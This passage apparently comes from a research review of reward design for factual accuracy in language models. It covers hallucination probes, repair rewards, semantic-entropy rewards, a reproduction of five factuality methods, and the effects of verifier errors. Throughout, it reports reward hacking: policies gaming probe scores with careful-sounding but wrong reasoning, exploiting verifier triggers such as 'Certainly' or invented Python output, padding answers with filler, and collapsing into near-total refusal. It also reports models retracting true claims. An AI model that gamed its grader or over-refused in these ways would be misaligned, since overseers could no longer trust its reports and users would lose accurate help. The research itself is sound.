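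*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested how well probes detect hallucinations in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. A simple probe had an 89% chance of giving a hallucinated detail a higher score than a true one. For a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the chance was 73%.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web page from a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests some reasons why a model could detect an error and write it anyway. People also ask models for fiction, so a model may not treat a question as a request for accurate recall. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident errors. The part of the network that represents doubt may have little influence on the part that chooses words. A probe also has the advantage that it can be applied to a claim after the model has finished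 writing it.

### Rewarding the repair of a false claim

In the paper behind that page, also called *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Gemma first writes a long answer to a question on a subject such as law, medicine or history. One probe finds the spans of text that state a checkable fact, and a second estimates the probability that each is false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the model is given the span again in a separate context and has to maintain, retract or correct it. In one case, the trained model wrote the wrong names for the YouTuber PewDiePie's parents, then wrote that it had no information about their names and that the reader should check.

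Two more probes score the repair, one for corrections and one for retractions. The original Gemma, prompted as a judge, checks that the repair is readable and specific. An unreadable repair gets a reward of −0.2, a vague one gets 0, and one that passes both checks gets roughly the probe's estimate of the chance that it succeeded. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the reward is capped at 0.62 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction.

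The signal comes partly from outside the model, because the probes need labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers twice each and graded about 660,000 repairs. The probes learn to imitate those verdicts, including any systematic errors. KLCF's truth score had a similar origin.

During training, the probes take their input from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. If they used the activations of the model being trained, that model could raise its reward by changing its activations while still writing the same false claims. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model being trained has to change what it writes to raise its reward. It could still find wording that scores well without being true.

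The reward applies only to repairs, so the original answer gets no credit for accuracy or detail. If the probes made no mistakes, B would be the only one of the five penicillin answers to provide anything to train on. The reward would not favor the padded answer, D, or penalize the short one, A, for its length. But it also would not encourage the model to write C instead of A.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

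Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations for a whole system that keeps the probes running after training and has the model write 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. The system then finds the most common type of repair and uses the candidate of that type with the highest probe score. The counts below are averages over three runs and rely on Gemini's labels for which claims were false.

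| Stage | False claims per answer | Points of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 17.5 | – |
| After training, without repairs | 15.8 | 10 |
| With repairs inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After crediting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 |

The last row subtracts the 3.1 false claims per answer that the model corrected or retracted and adds the 0.9 true claims it wrongly changed.

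Training alone therefore removed 10% of the false claims, and the trained model without the probes would still make almost 16 false claims per answer. The largest part of the reduction comes from how each inserted repair changes the text after it. The model builds less on its earlier errors and seems to become more careful. Much of this effect needs no training, since the original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, already reduced false claims by 31%. Choosing among 32 candidate repairs adds little, since the published counts imply a reduction of about 57% with a single repair per claim.

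The 10% reduction is still notable because the reward never scored the original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labelled repairs left the number of false claims almost unchanged in the one run that Prasad and colleagues evaluated. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. With repairs inserted, the total fell to 59.1, but the number of claims that Gemini did not label false rose from 46 to almost 50.

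Training also made the model too ready to retract true claims. About one in seven of the probes' flags is wrong. Before training, Gemma stood by nearly 40% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, and afterwards by almost none. The reward rules give points only for corrections and retractions, so defending a true claim received no points. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In an answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it said.

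### Checks for reward hacking, and the cost

The most useful check for reward hacking is Gemini's grading of the repairs after training. The policy's success rate for single repairs rose from 17% to 52%, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to exploit the probes. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so this check can't detect errors that Gemini and the probes share. Prasad and colleagues examined more than 500 labelled examples by hand but don't report an error rate.

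Other checks showed little damage from training. Scores on ten standard tests stayed about the same, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. The probes also selected repairs as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, so training had not made those activations misleading.

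Asking Gemma to rate candidate repairs worked much worse than reading its activations with a probe. With 256 candidate repairs from the untrained model, choosing by probe successfully repaired 34.5% of correctly flagged claims, compared with 21.8% when choosing by Gemma's own rating out of 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more. These results fit the idea that activations reflect doubt that the text doesn't express, although the probes also had the advantage of being trained on Gemini's labels.

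A probe can fail badly as a reward even when it is very accurate before training. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. Their probe had a 98% chance of scoring a correct solution above a wrong one. When its score was the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while the score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, every answer was written in the style of a careful solution, with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step", and most were wrong. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's prevented this failure.

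Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran their probe on a separate copy of the model, but they replaced that copy with the latest version of the policy in every round. Goodfire kept its copy fixed, trained its probes on far more examples, and used judges to screen out vague repairs. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but none guarantees that it would last, because Goodfire's training reward includes no check that a repair is true. Prasad and colleagues concede that further optimisation might teach the model to evade the probes.

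They estimate that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818. Having Gemini grade every repair with a web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price of 3.5 cents per search, and assuming one search per request, those labels would have cost roughly $58,000. With the labels included, grading with Gemini would cost less than six times as much as using probes for a first run, although later runs can reuse the probes.

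### Agreement between samples

Comparing several answers to the same question requires no labels at all. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Fleming won the Nobel Prize and groups the answers by meaning, so that "1945" and "he won it in 1945" count as the same. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of ten sampled answers is 0 if they all agree and 2.3 if they all differ. If six answers are 1945, two are 1944, one is 1943 and one is 1946, the entropy is 1.09. The method treats scattered answers as a sign that the model is guessing. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so comparing them adds little computation.

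In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (October 2025), An and Xu turned agreement between samples into a reward for each answer. The model gives a short answer and marks it "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstaining. A small language model groups ten sampled answers by meaning. An answer in a group of at least five earns 1 if marked "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns 1 if marked "unsure". All other combinations earn 0. Like RLCR, this trains the model to state its confidence, but the reward checks that confidence against agreement between samples instead of truth.

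An and Xu trained two models on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and tested them on ParaRel and three other sets. Their reliability score, out of 100, is high only if a model keeps answering questions it originally got right and declines to answer those it got wrong. The table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B under their reward and under one based on the semantic entropy of the whole group.

| Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Reliability: entropy reward | Reliability: An and Xu's reward |
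|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 44.1 | 51.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 51.7 | 51.3 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 27.6 | 20.4 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
| SciQ | 68.8 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

The new reward did best on all three unfamiliar datasets, and Llama3-8B showed the same pattern. However, the caution reduced accuracy on Natural Questions by about a quarter.

These results also depend on a second reward that An and Xu added for matching the known correct answer. When they removed it, the model abstained from almost every question, because it could earn the full reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure". Ten identical wrong answers marked "sure" would also earn the full reward. Rewarding agreement alone therefore did not favor correct answers, and the second reward can't be used for free-form questions, which have no single correct answer to match.

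Long answers are also harder to compare. In the test on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, semantic entropy had a 68% chance of scoring a hallucinated detail above a true one, compared with 89% for the probe. FAITH, a method in the next section, also uses agreement between samples.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer, 1944, in all ten samples. Because the samples agree perfectly, An and Xu's confidence reward gives 1 to every answer marked "sure" and 0 to every answer marked "unsure". Training then makes "unsure" marks rarer, although the reader needs that warning here. If all ten answers are already marked "sure", they earn the same total reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them.

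Directly rewarding agreement with the majority answer can make such errors permanent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that the policy converges on its initial majority answer if the majority stays the same and each update makes it more likely. For example, if each round doubled the odds of the majority answer, a model that initially gave the answer 1944 in 60% of samples would give it in 98% after five rounds. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how, in prolonged training of this kind, the model's self-assigned reward can keep rising while its accuracy falls. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

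In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of signal on short questions. They called an error consistent if all 15 random samples repeated the model's main answer. The table shows each signal's chance of separating a wrong answer from a right one, as a range across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary (%) | Consistent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
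| Semantic entropy | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| Probe, trained on other questions | 86–92 | 69–79 |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 86–96 | 75–86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, and sometimes does worse than chance. Probes also do worse on these errors but remain somewhat useful. Consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models grow, because larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones.

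Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes struggle because activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject, not whether the statement is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly say he was born there, and its activations will look much like those behind a correct fact. Existing detectors had only a 48% to 69% chance of separating errors driven by such associations from correct answers, compared with 86% to 93% for other errors. Training the model to refuse worked on 33% of the association-driven errors and 82% of the others.

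The contrast comes partly from the method. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as association-driven if it relied on the subject's name at least as much as the average correct answer did, so they selected errors that resemble correct recall. Such errors still made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular subjects, and all other errors made up 34%. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent confident mistakes, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found some on questions where the model had the correct knowledge.

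Goodfire's system has the same weakness to some degree. With repairs inserted, its probes missed 44% of the false claims, and a missed claim gets no repair. Training also seems to have helped less with missed claims. In the published counts without repairs, false claims that the probes caught fell by 12% after training, while those they missed fell by 7%.

A probe on a second model can catch some errors that a probe on the first model misses. Hexiang Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. They therefore had another model read each answer and combined a probe on that model with the original probe. This raised detection of consistent errors from 75–86% to 81–93%. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 87%, compared with 83% for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself.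 A reward based on this method would again depend on an outside checker, although this one needs no web search.

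## Five published methods retrained and compared

Researchers who propose a reward, whether it comes from web searches, checklists or a model's own activations, usually test it with a base model, questions and a checker they chose themselves. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They rebuilt each method in the setting of its own paper, then used each one to train the same base model and compared the results on the same tests. None of the published results held up in full, and on the shared tests none of the methods clearly beat the original model.

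The five methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH, and Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

### Four other ways to train for factuality

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tested which biographies a model should learn from. Llama-2 7B had a FActScore of 39.1 when it wrote from memory and 55.4 when it could read retrieved documents. But fine-tuning it on the more accurate biographies gave a lower score (35.7) than fine-tuning it on those it had written from memory (37.9), as one would expect from Schulman's argument against imitation. FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual questions and on human answers to other requests. It then applies DPO, with some answer pairs ranked by helpfulness and others by factual precision.

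*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers instead of pairs. An answer counts as desirable if its $F_1@100$ is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as desirable only if every claim in it is supported. Training makes desirable answers and sentences more likely and the rest less likely. Setting $K$ to 100 strongly favours long answers. On Gemma 2B, $F_1@100$ rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, mostly because the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

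*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to short questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains a point for following the required format or loses one for breaking it, and gains up to one more depending on the share of claims in its reasoning that are supported. Without these adjustments, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p - 1$ on average, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is below two thirds. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model this way cut its wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the number of correct answers stayed at five.

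*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses short questions. It samples six answers to each one, counts how many are correct, and measures their agreement with semantic entropy. These two measures place the question in one of four categories, according to whether the model seems to know the answer and whether it answers consistently. The prompt then includes a description of the category. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus an adjustment of up to 2 points in either direction that depends on the category. Because the adjustment is the same for every answer to a question, it can't make one answer score higher than another. Finally, a separate model reads Wikipedia passages and revises the answer.

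### Rebuilding each method in its own setting

The table compares the published results with the new ones. An arrow runs from the comparison model to the model trained with the method.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, released model | Change in F1@100 (points) | +7.3 | +2.7 |
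| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy when answering (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| Meta's method | Biography precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Meta's method | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision gain from reinforcement learning (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME again made biographies more accurate than standard training did, though by less than half the published margin. Lin and colleagues had claimed that FLAME did not reduce helpfulness, but the judge preferred the rebuilt model's answers only 37.7% of the time. The original team released no code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own, and they also used a newer judge. They can't tell how much of the drop in helpfulness comes from these changes.

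The clearest success was Huang and Chen's released FactAlign model. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the Llama-3 8B model it started from, with about the same number of claims per answer. The gain also held when Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence. Retraining FactAlign on Gemma 2B lowered the score, but that run left out the general preference data used in the original. Huang and Chen's score also fell slightly when they left out the same data, so the failed run is weak evidence about the full method.

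KnowRL's released model also matched its published score, but it did so by refusing most questions, and the score leaves out refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, training raised the refusal rate from 10.2% to 93.0% and cut the number of correct answers from nine to two. The score still rose from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35). The main results table in *KnowRL* reports a smaller rise, from 2.1% to 2.8%, on its own 300 questions.

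When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. These runs either skipped the supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. A fifth run with the paper's settings refused only 0.2% of the time, but its average reward was −0.64. Under the published formula, a model that refused every question in the correct format would receive a reward of 2. Constant refusal therefore earns a much higher reward than the fifth run achieved, and that run's model stayed useful because it never learned to refuse constantly.

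The rebuilt version of Meta's method ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, on two or three graphics processors instead of 40. It also used LoRA, which reduces the computing needed by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Amatya and colleagues predicted before the evaluation that the gain would be far below the published one. The average reward barely changed, rising from 0.70 to 0.72, so the run couldn't show whether a higher reward leads to more truthful answers. The run gives reason to expect little from a tenth of the training, but it does not refute Meta's result.

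Still, the short reinforcement learning run may not explain the whole gap. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the supervised stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues trained on the same released examples, and precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Scores for the same untrained model also differ by about nine points between the two papers, so part of the disagreement must come from the questions or the checking.

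FAITH's reinforcement learning stage improved precision on two of four question sets. That run used about a tenth of the training questions and left out the final revision step. The model almost never refused to answer, even though FAITH's classifier marked 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as unknown to the model. The supervised examples included no refusals, and the reward scores a refusal no higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

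Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five original teams about mismatches between the papers and the released materials. Only FAITH's team had replied by the time Amatya and colleagues published. It supplied missing data for the revision step and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

### One model, four tests

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, using LoRA adapters. They tested short answers on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and the 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a popular misconception. They tested longer answers on 495 biographies and 253 factual requests known as Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones. The last column counts only claims that a language model judged relevant to the request.

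| Training | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA declined (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) | Claims per biography | Biography precision (%) | Biography F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 0.291 |
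| FactGRPO (Meta) | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its biographies are so short, averaging three words compared with 274 for the untrained model. When only relevant claims count, its precision is significantly above the untrained model's, but its $F_1$ is close to zero. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so biographies are a harsh test of their method. Amatya and colleagues include them because Dong and colleagues' paper presents FAITH as a way to improve factuality in general. FAITH also did badly on short questions, answering 95% of SimpleQA wrongly. The untrained model answered about 15% wrongly and declined most of the others.

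The only other significant gain is FactGRPO's on biographies, from 0.325 without training to 0.342. This gain is small, and it is not significant if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. On the short questions in SimpleQA, FactGRPO gave a few more correct answers than the untrained model, but it declined half as often, and its wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%.

Most of these changes appeared before reinforcement learning or preference training began. The next table shows each model after its supervised stage and after the full method. FactAlign is missing because it had no supervised stage of its own.

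| Method | SimpleQA declined (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) | Biography precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 86.0 → 85.1 | 43.1 → 42.4 | 33.4 → 33.8 |
| KnowRL | 83.1 → 82.2 | 40.1 → 40.3 | 27.0 → 28.1 |
| FactGRPO (Meta) | 41.6 → 41.4 | 23.6 → 23.1 | 35.3 → 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.1 → 0.0 | 16.5 → 17.0 | 37.3 → 37.4 |

FactGRPO's extra wrong answers on SimpleQA therefore came from its supervised examples, not from Meta's reward. Its gain on biographies probably came from them too, since its $F_1@20$ before the relevance filter was 0.394 after the supervised stage and 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

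Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters less than the reward. Their data provide little evidence about the effect of either, because neither kind of training changed the models much after the supervised stage. They trained each method once, so the variation between runs is unknown. A larger model, longer training or updates to all the weights might have given different results.

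FLAME was also at a disadvantage because its main idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, while the shared comparison reused answers written by Llama-2 70B.

Noisy tests alone don't explain the missing gains. A comparison that can detect a difference of 0.017 in $F_1$ would have shown a 20-point rise in precision like the one Meta reported, so the models did not improve that much. None of the five methods works reliably at this scale, which is useful for a developer with a modest budget to know.

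### What the rewards paid for

Amatya and colleagues also counted filler claims, which are true but beside the point. For every method except FAITH, about two fifths of the biographies contained at least one. Meta's reward rose with the number of filler claims.

One request was for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model trained with an early version of Meta's reward that lacked the relevance term wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, whereas a plain refusal would have scored zero. Answer B, the detailed penicillin answer with four errors, scored only 0.76, or 0.86 with the relevance bonus. Under this reward, a model that knows nothing about a person scores best by saying so and then writing about something else.

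It is less clear that training taught the model to write filler. The relevance filter removed 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims per biography and 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1, about the same share. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 20% for the untrained model and 25% for FactGRPO. The untrained model already wrote plenty of filler, and the short training run did little to change that. The findings show a weakness in the reward that a model could exploit with longer training, and Meta's runs without the relevance term suggest that it would.

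The rewards designed for short questions failed on long answers in other ways. KnowRL's factual term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but an open request has no title to look up. The model also never used the required format on such requests, so the rewards for different answers could differ only through the correctness verdict. FAITH's reward accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so "Fleming" would be accepted when the reference is "Alexander Fleming". This rule allows short answers but does not require them. The supervised examples, which were only a few words long, pushed the model more strongly towards brevity.

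Amatya and colleagues also used all five rewards to score answers from four of the trained models, leaving out FAITH's very short answers. If training against a reward works, the trained model's answers should score higher on it than the untrained model's do. This clearly happened in only two cases. FactAlign's answers scored slightly higher on FactAlign's reward, and FactGRPO's scored much higher on Meta's, but only because every other model failed the format check and got −1. FLAME's answers scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's did, which suggests that the training failed to optimise the reward. The result therefore can't show whether optimising it would have helped.

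### How much the scores depend on the measuring tools

Some choices about how to measure factuality changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

| Change in the measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
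| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
| Replace GPT-4o as the judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

The first two rows leave out FAITH, whose answers contain too few claims to compare. Changing the evidence used to check claims can also change how the methods rank. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's with web search, but significantly above it when the person's Wikipedia article was the only evidence. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, so a model scores well on this test mostly by choosing facts that an encyclopedia would include.

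When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It also counted bare song titles as supported claims in one biography of the singer Mindy Smith. In another, it gave separate credit for "community leader" and "an community leader".

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found similar problems with methods that change how a model picks its words without retraining all of it. One add-on appeared to improve TruthfulQA scores by 7.5 points under loose test conditions, but on the full benchmark with stricter controls it scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, a difference within the noise. The result also depended on the judge. On the same 100 questions, one judge put the add-on one point ahead of the unmodified model and another put it 21 points behind. Asking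 Llama-3 8B to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points, so the benchmark can register a large improvement. The same instruction didn't help Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, although it helped on two other tests.

To check the automatic labels, two members of Amatya's team each judged the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They judged that 24 were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the claims on which people disagree are probably harder. VeriScore agreed with one of them 80% of the time and with the other 75%.

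VeriScore's most common mistake was rejecting true claims. The two people agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, its true precision would be about 57%, not 35%. The language model that judged relevance also tended to remove claims it should have kept. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the real loss of precision from filler may be little more than half of what the table shows.

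The audit included only 50 claims from each model, too few to establish that VeriScore's errors affect every method equally. Equal errors would lower all the scores without changing their order. But if VeriScore rejects true facts more often when they are obscure, it would make a model that writes detailed answers look worse than one that keeps to well-known facts.

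## How grader errors change what a model learns

When a verifier keeps rejecting a true claim, such as that Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital, the model learns to leave it out. The model also learns to make false claims that the verifier keeps accepting, such as that Fleming won the Nobel Prize in 1944. Accepting false claims is usually worse for readers, who can look up a missing fact but have little reason to check a date that the model states with confidence. The accuracy a verifier needs for training to help depends on which of these errors it makes and whether they are random or follow a pattern.

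### How much random error training can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the simplest answer. They assume that the verifier gives every answer a 1 or a 0 and makes its mistakes at random. If it accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, the average rewards differ by

$$J = a - b$$

Let $J$ be the share of correct answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes wrong answers rarer when $J$ is positive. When $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3. In theory, it trains the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect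 verifier, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at zero when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python.

By this standard, almost any verifier is good enough. Hand checks of VeriScore's labels found error rates that imply a $J$ of about 0.57 for single claims. But real training runs end before the slower learning catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, reports the final scores from the Python experiment at a $J$ of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

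Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for every answer to a random 20% of questions, the model's score fell by less than one percentage point. At 30%, it fell by two points, although the confidence intervals include larger losses in both cases. Reversing every result for a question flips the sign of every advantage in that group of answers, so at a 20% rate the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Reversing the results for individual answers lowered the score more. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 with no errors.

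Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a verifier, a language model that predicted the tests' results. The policy scored much higher with a larger verifier: 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Even the smaller verifier helped, since the untrained model scored 0.487, but these are single runs.

Wrong reference answers are more harmful than randomly reversed grades. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mathematics model trained on incorrect references had accuracy 8.5% to 10.0% lower than one trained on clean references, and no better than one rewarded for format alone. The incorrect references were mistakes that models had made, so a policy could be rewarded for repeating a common mistake.

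Gupta and Joshi's review also includes an experiment in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These results suggest only a rough minimum for judge accuracy, because accuracy measured before training poorly predicts which errors the model will find. In another experiment in the review, a far more accurate verifier raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

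### Wrong answers that always pass

Random errors partly cancel out because the same wrong answer passes one time and fails the next. If a certain kind of wrong answer always passes, the model can learn to produce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such faults into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained small models to add and subtract decimals. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. Another version accepted anything containing "python". The model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

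The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong sums within a certain distance of the right answer, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier to accept only the wrong sums on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

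False rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer on a subject, the model can't learn from those answers. In factual writing, this could happen with subjects that the search engine covers poorly.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how wrong answers that always pass the verifier become more common during training. Its model divides answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If $p$ is the share of answers that pass and $q$ is the share of passing answers that are wrong, the average reward is $p$, but the share of all answers that are correct is only $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to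 0.65. The reward almost doubles, but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to about 32%.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the policy makes one choice for each question. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start. The reward rose in all three cases.

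The starting mix of correct answers and accepted errors matters because both earn the same reward. Training therefore reinforces each in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, so accepted errors are reinforced more as they become more common. Learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones can strengthen or oppose this effect, because it may also make accepted errors more or less likely, depending on what they have in common with correct answers.

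The same verifier can therefore help on one subject and harm on another. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. On an obscure subject where the model is right only 10% of the time, 47% are wrong. Both cases have an initial $J$ of 0.9, so the model would be expected to improve steadily if the errors were random. Binary RAR's resistance to noise in the verifier's ratings does not help here, because a false answer that the verifier always accepts earns the full reward.

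Errors that a grader accepts do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against ordinary code tests that missed some bugs. The share of accepted errors stayed flat in two of its three sets of runs and fell in the third, even though nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs. One likely reason is that each weak test had its own gap, so exploiting one did not help with the next. False dates may behave similarly, since learning a wrong birthday for one person gives a model no information about anyone else's. Padding an answer or inventing details too obscure to check can earn reward on almost any question, so these habits are more likely to spread.

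The evidence closest to free-form writing comes from the medical training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gupta and Joshi, when a weak verifier marked answers against a checklist, the share of newly credited points that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong verifier.

### What audits restore

A developer cannot detect this problem by watching the reward. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, which includes every answer, verdict and update, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Therefore, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Penalties for moving away from the starting model have the same limit, because they contain no information about which answers are true.

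An auditor supplies the missing information by checking some of the accepted answers, and training then pushes the policy away from those that turn out to be wrong. This push could also make similar correct answers less likely, so Moya and colleagues remove the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. To a first approximation, each accepted error that the remaining push prevents is then replaced by a correct answer.

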